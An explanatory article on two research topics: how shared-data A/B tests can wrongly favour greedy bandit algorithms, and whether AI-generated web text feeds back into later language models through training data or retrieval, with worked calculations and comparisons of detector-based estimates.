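A company that only wants to deploy the better of two algorithms may not need to know the exact difference between them. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies when an ordinary test with shared data ranks them correctly. This depends on how much each algorithm explores, meaning how often it tries options that do not currently look best.

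In a simple example based on their model, a website recommends one of two cleaning companies to each customer. Company A satisfies 60 per cent of customers and company B satisfies 80 per cent, but the website has to learn this from ratings. A greedy algorithm always recommends the company with the higher average rating so far. If B's first few customers are unhappy, the algorithm may never recommend B again, and the website then satisfies 20 fewer customers per 100 than if it always recommended B. If this happens in one launch out of five, the average loss is 4 satisfied customers per 100.

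A second algorithm chooses a company at random for one customer in ten, and otherwise recommends the one with the higher rating. The ratings soon show that B is better. Half of the random choices still go to A, so 1 fewer customer per 100 is satisfied than if the algorithm always recommended B.

| Satisfied customers lost per 100 | Greedy algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm runs alone | 4 | 1 |
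| The two share data in an A/B test | about 0 | 1 |

In the shared test, the greedy algorithm learns about B from the other algorithm's experiments without bearing the losses from them. It therefore wins the test, even though it is the worse choice when it runs alone. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the greedy algorithm's total loss grows in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with any of a broad class of exploring algorithms.

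The test ranks the algorithms correctly when the worse one explores too much. An algorithm that chose at random for half its customers would lose 5 per 100 when run alone and still lose 5 with shared data, because the extra information does not stop it from choosing at random.

Li and colleagues suggest a check that fits how companies usually launch software, which is to move users gradually to the apparent winner. If overall performance falls as the winner's share of users rises, the test may have picked the wrong algorithm. In the cleaning example, performance would fall only once too few customers were left with the exploring algorithm to reveal that B was better, so a company that stopped the check early could miss the drop.

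The proofs assume that each option has a fixed average quality, however often the algorithms recommend it. They cover feedback through what an algorithm learns, but not through changes in people's tastes. If repeated recommendations make customers like company A more, which algorithm is better can change during the test, even if the algorithms share no data.

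## Is AI-generated text feeding back into new models?

Language models learn largely from text on the web, and people now publish a great deal of text that language models wrote. This forms a feedback loop only if model-written text reaches the web, enters the training sets of later models and changes what those models write. Researchers have measured fairly well how much model-written text reaches the web. They have studied its effect on later models, under the name "model collapse", mainly in theory and in laboratory experiments.

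### How model collapse works

When developers repeatedly train generative models on model-generated data, the models' output loses rare content and then variety. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024.

Rare topics disappear from the output of successive models mainly because of sampling error. Suppose 1 in 50 documents mentions a rare disease, and a model reproduces this proportion exactly. A developer then trains a second model on 100 documents generated by the first. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If none does, the second model never mentions it, and neither does any later model that learns only from its predecessor's output. A topic that still appears can become more or less common from one generation to the next.

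A normal distribution, or bell curve, loses its spread in a similar way. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 numbers, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Then draw 100 numbers from the new distribution and repeat. Each fit measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is, so the fitted variance is slightly too small on average:

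expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance

The expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent per generation, to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, after 100 generations.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes this bias but doesn't prevent collapse. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that with the corrected formula the expected variance stays at its original value, yet the actual variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. If the variance rises by half and then falls by half, the two changes average zero, but the result is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In a typical run with samples of 100, the variance falls from 1 to about 0.36 after 100 generations. The average over all runs remains 1 because the variance grows very large in a few runs.

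Bigger samples slow the collapse. Ott proves that the variance is certain to shrink to zero unless the sample sizes M₁, M₂, M₃, … grow fast enough to keep the sum 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + 1/M₃ + … finite. Sample sizes of 100, 200, 300 and so on grow too slowly, but 100, 400, 900 and so on grow fast enough.

Shumailov and colleagues identified two further sources of error in real models. A model may be too simple to represent its data, and training may fail to find the best fit. These errors also build up over generations.

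### Keeping the original data

In these examples, each generation discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the outcome changes when a developer instead adds generated data to the original data.

Ott extends their result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from several features. The first dataset is real. Each model then supplies the answers for the next dataset, with some random noise, and the next model trains on them. With d features, T examples in each dataset and a noise variance of σ², the expected error after n generations, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

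if each dataset replaces the last: σ² × d × n / (T − d − 1)

if the developer keeps them all: σ² × d × the sum of 1 / (k(kT − d − 1)) for k = 1 to n

With 10 features, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, the error grows by 0.1 per generation if the developer replaces the old data each time, reaching 10 after 100 generations. If the developer keeps all the data, the error never exceeds about 0.16.

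However, an error of 0.16 is still worse than the 0.1 from the first real dataset alone. A hundred real datasets would have reduced the error to about 0.001. Keeping the old data therefore limits the damage in this model, but the generated data add nothing useful.

Dohmatob and colleagues make the stronger claim that a synthetic share as small as 0.1 per cent can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because a model's error can stop falling without growing indefinitely.

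Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures, and that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training methods. Ott, citing them, counts at least eight definitions in use. Whether a system counts as collapsing can depend on the definition. In the normal distribution example, the variance shrinks to zero, which is collapse by one definition, but the distance between the fitted and original distributions settles at a finite value, which is not collapse by another.

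### Correcting a detector's errors

To find out how much AI-generated text has reached the web, researchers run detectors on archived pages. A detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. If both error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of AI pages (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of human pages (its false alarm rate). If it flags 30 per cent of all pages, the true share of AI pages is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 29 per cent. Out of 1,000 pages, about 294 contain AI text, and the detector flags 265 of them, along with 35 of the 706 human pages.

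False alarms and missed detections almost cancel here, but false alarms matter much more when AI text is rare. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives the example of a web where AI text dominates 5 per cent of sites. A detector that caught all of these sites but had a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would still be wrong about a sixth of the sites it flagged.

If the error rates are unknown, the true share is not identifiable from the flags. Each of these combinations is consistent with a detector that flags 30 per cent of pages:

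| | False alarm rate of 5% | False alarm rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 90% | 29% AI | 25% AI |
| Sensitivity of 70% | 38% AI | 33% AI |

Scanning more pages would not narrow this range, so researchers need other data to estimate the error rates.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated false alarm rates using old web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied large parts of the web since 2008. They assumed that pages archived before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so nearly every flag on them is a mistake. They had set their main detector to give 1 per cent false alarms on benchmark texts, but on the old pages the rate was 4.5 per cent for English and 28.5 per cent for pages that mixed English with another language. They also ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither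 of which the main detector had flagged, so the main detector's flags were probably false alarms and not early AI text.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody knows which recent web pages contain AI text, so Visokay and colleagues estimated it from collections of texts with known authorship. They left out texts similar to those the main detector had trained on. Including them would have raised the detector's apparent sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text from about 73 to 90 per cent and lowered the estimated share of AI pages by roughly a fifth. Most of the remaining AI text came from models from around 2023. For languages other than English, the detector's sensitivity was only 36 per cent, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the test collections did not cover.

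The researchers' statistical model allows both error rates to change once after 2021. But the number of flags would drop if either sensitivity or the amount of AI text fell, and only their prior assumption about how much sensitivity might change separates the two explanations.

A second detector can supply more information if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector, which measures how predictable text is, on English pages. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the human pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. On AI text they tended to miss the same pages, which biases the estimate downwards. The second detector was also hardly better than chance on ordinary web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on the first.

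### How much of the web is AI-generated?

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 22.9 to 24.4. This is probably the best current estimate, because it covers all languages and corrects for detector errors. Among English-language pages, the figure was 32.8 per cent. The overall share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

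Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found much less in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. They used the same archive and main detector but flagged only 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. They did not correct for the detector's errors, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, according to the methodology Pew Research Center published for the study. If that was its false alarm rate, the detector would have to miss about 72 per cent of AI pages for the true share to be 32.8 per cent.

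The two studies used different thresholds for flagging a page and prepared the pages differently. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and excluded pages where that text was shorter than 500 characters, while Bestvater and colleagues used the archive's own plain-text copies. The narrow interval around 24 per cent doesn't include the uncertainty from choices like these.

Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35 per cent of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The share among all pages is lower because many of them are older. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a publication date, and those pages may not be typical.

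He and Govindan scored 15 pages from each website and used the spread of scores to decide whether AI had written most of the site's prose. Judging whole sites reduces the effect of mistakes on single pages, and in tests the method misclassified only 0.12 per cent of human-written sites. One of these hosted the Bible, which is very predictable to language models because it appears often in their training data. The share of sites dominated by AI text rose from 2.0 per cent in late 2022 to 20.9 per cent in 2026. He and Govindan call this a lower bound because their detector misses text from the newest models.

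| Study | What it counted | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, corrected for detector errors | 24% of all pages, 32.8% of English-only pages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages flagged by a detector, uncorrected | 10% of all pages, 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
| He and Govindan | English websites with mostly AI-generated prose | 20.9% of sites |

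The studies differ on the level, but all three found a steep rise. The first link of the loop therefore exists.

### From the web into training sets

Visokay and colleagues note that developers train the most widely used language models on filtered text from Common Crawl. The crawl contains AI text, but the share in a finished training set may be higher or lower than 24 per cent, depending on which pages the developer selects. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, 11.6 per cent of pages from the most central sites, and about 6 per cent of pages from educational and government sites.

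Ordinary quality filters don't remove AI-generated text, which is usually fluent and well formed. He and Govindan examined only pages that had passed a training-data filter, which rejects repetitive text and pages that are mostly lists. AI text still dominated a fifth of the remaining sites.

Developers can also filter out AI text specifically. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lists data cleaning, watermarking and policies on synthetic data among developers' responses to model collapse, along with "blissful ignorance" in some cases. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds to its text so that software can recognise the text later. Watermarking helps only with text from models that use it.

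Racca and colleagues also study in theory how much harm a model's own output can do. A generator sees a stream of sentences from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid sentences. In their version, the stream may also contain the generator's earlier outputs, including its mistakes. If some fixed number of examples is enough for every language under consideration, the replayed outputs do no harm. If the number needed depends on the language, a generator can handle some collections of languages without replay but not with it.

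Excluding every sentence a generator has produced before doesn't solve the feedback problem, because people may also have written some of those sentences. Similarly, a developer who deletes everything that looks like model output also deletes some human writing.

Many developers also generate training text on purpose. Ott describes systems in which a verifier accepts or rejects each generated passage before it enters the training set. For example, a developer could keep only generated programs that pass their tests. The tests add information the model did not have, so this differs from the repeated copying in the model-collapse calculations. The model's output still feeds into a later model, but it can make that model better. The share of AI text in a training set is therefore not enough to predict whether the next model will lose variety.

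### Rising similarity in Wikipedia text

Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, looked for signs of the whole loop in English Wikipedia pages from Common Crawl. They used a language model to turn each page into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning and style. For each year from 2013 to 2025, they calculated the average similarity between pages on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same).

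Similarity rose, and they fitted this curve to it:

similarity = 0.35 + 0.0935 × (1 − e^(−0.1029 × (year − 2013)))

The curve reaches 90 per cent of its total rise in 2035, and Satharasi and Iyengar predict model collapse after that. But the similarity on the curve at that point is only 0.434, compared with 0.416 in 2025, and nothing in the study shows that models would fail at that level.

The timing is a bigger problem. On the fitted curve, about 85 per cent of the rise between 2013 and 2025 had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. The curve is also steepest at the beginning, rising by 0.009 in the first year and by 0.003 in the last, although chatbots should have had much more influence by then.

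Satharasi and Iyengar suggest that the early rise came from websites using older neural networks for tasks such as translation. They link a marked increase around 2019 to 2021 to the arrival of larger language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. However, they did not measure AI text in any year, and Visokay and colleagues, using a commercial detector, found almost none on the web before 2022. That check covered the web in general and might have missed text from older translation programs, but it makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the rise.

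Wikipedia could have become more uniform for other reasons. Editors may have adopted stricter house rules or written more articles on similar subjects, such as individual footballers. Common Crawl may have archived a different mix of pages each year. Satharasi and Iyengar acknowledge that the number of pages varied between years and could have affected the results. They also say they selected addresses containing "wikipedia.com", although Wikipedia's articles are at wikipedia.org. Unless that is a misprint, it is unclear which pages they analysed.

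A better test would compare articles on the same subjects, written in the same years, with and without AI text. That could show whether AI makes web text more uniform, but to show a feedback loop, researchers would also need evidence that training on this text makes later models' writing less varied.

### A loop that needs no retraining

AI-generated text can also influence a model's answers without entering its training set. Many chatbots search the web and use the pages they find to write an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If people publish those answers as articles, the chatbot may later find the articles and use them as sources:

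answer → published article → search results → later answer

This could happen within days, while a loop through training has to wait for a new model.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated the process with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They work for Graphite, a company with a tool for tracking prompts. Each simulation started with a question and real web pages that a commercial AI system had cited when answering it. In every round, the model answered the question ten times, turned one or more of the answers into articles, and added the articles to its sources.

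The researchers tested two kinds of question. Some asked for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in a city, and their answers counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things. Others asked for advice, and their answers counted as collapsed when the answers in every pair the researchers checked were essentially the same. The table shows the share of questions with collapsed answers in the main tests of GPT-5.2 Chat, an OpenAI model.

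| How the model's articles entered its sources | Comparisons: start → end | Advice: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| They replaced every source in each round | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| They replaced one source in each round | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| They joined a pool that the model searched | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

Of the 1,528 simulations, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse, a figure that includes some questions whose answers were already the same at the start. The answers did not collapse when the researchers added none of the model's own articles.

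One example used the question "Who are the best streamers on the video site Twitch?" At first, the ten answers named different people, and xQc appeared in half of them. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all the answers or none. xQc was in all of them, and Ninja, who had often appeared at first, was in none. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers remained, so the final list depended partly on chance in the early sampling, as in model collapse.

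The model also cited its own articles at a higher rate than other sources, so sampling was not the only cause. In the second round of one test, it cited 39 per cent of its own articles, compared with 9 per cent of the original sources that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7 per cent of those classed as human. Part of the difference arose because the model's articles answered the question more directly. But among sources with top marks for directness, relevance and organisation, it cited 38 per cent of its own and 13 per cent of the others. Druck and Smith can't tell whether this was because of the articles' style or because their claims matched the model's own.

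AI text from other sources had much less effect. About 40 per cent of the original pages for the comparison questions appeared to be AI-generated, yet only 3 per cent of those questions started with collapsed answers. The share of AI text among a chatbot's sources is therefore a poor measure of how strong this loop is. The number of those sources that repeat the chatbot's own earlier answers matters more, but an ordinary AI detector cannot measure that. A detector would also miss an article that a person wrote after asking a chatbot for ideas.

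The simulations leave out several things that could weaken the loop. Nobody publishes new human articles during the simulations, and in two of the three designs the model always receives its own articles, whether or not a search engine would have found them. Commercial systems may also remove near-identical results. Druck and Smith say they have not proved that this collapse is already happening, but their experiments show that it can happen without any change to the model, so keeping AI text out of training data would not prevent it.

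### Why better benchmark scores don't settle the question

New models have continued to score higher on benchmarks as AI text has spread. This is good evidence against a general decline in their abilities, but weak evidence about variety, because most benchmarks check whether an answer is correct, and a model that gives the same correct answer every time gets full marks. In Druck and Smith's study, a language model rated the self-written articles as no less accurate than the original sources, so a test of accuracy might not have detected the narrowing.

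Average scores can also hide the loss of rare knowledge, which is where model collapse begins. Suppose 95 per cent of a benchmark's questions cover common subjects and 5 per cent rare ones. If accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent on the common questions and falls from 60 to 20 per cent on the rare ones, the overall score still rises from 79 to 86.5 per cent.

To measure variety, researchers have to collect many answers to the same question or compare many texts, as Qiu and colleagues did with users' messages to chatbots. A decline in variety could come from AI text in the training data, but it could also arise because developers train models to give answers that people rate highly.

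A new model can score higher than its predecessor even if AI text in its training data harmed it, because developers also improve their methods and use more computing power. A developer could separate these effects by training two otherwise identical models, one on the full web data and one without the pages that a detector flags. If the model trained on the full data gave less varied answers, AI text would be the likely cause. The filtered data would still contain AI text that the detector missed, so the comparison would probably underestimate the effect.
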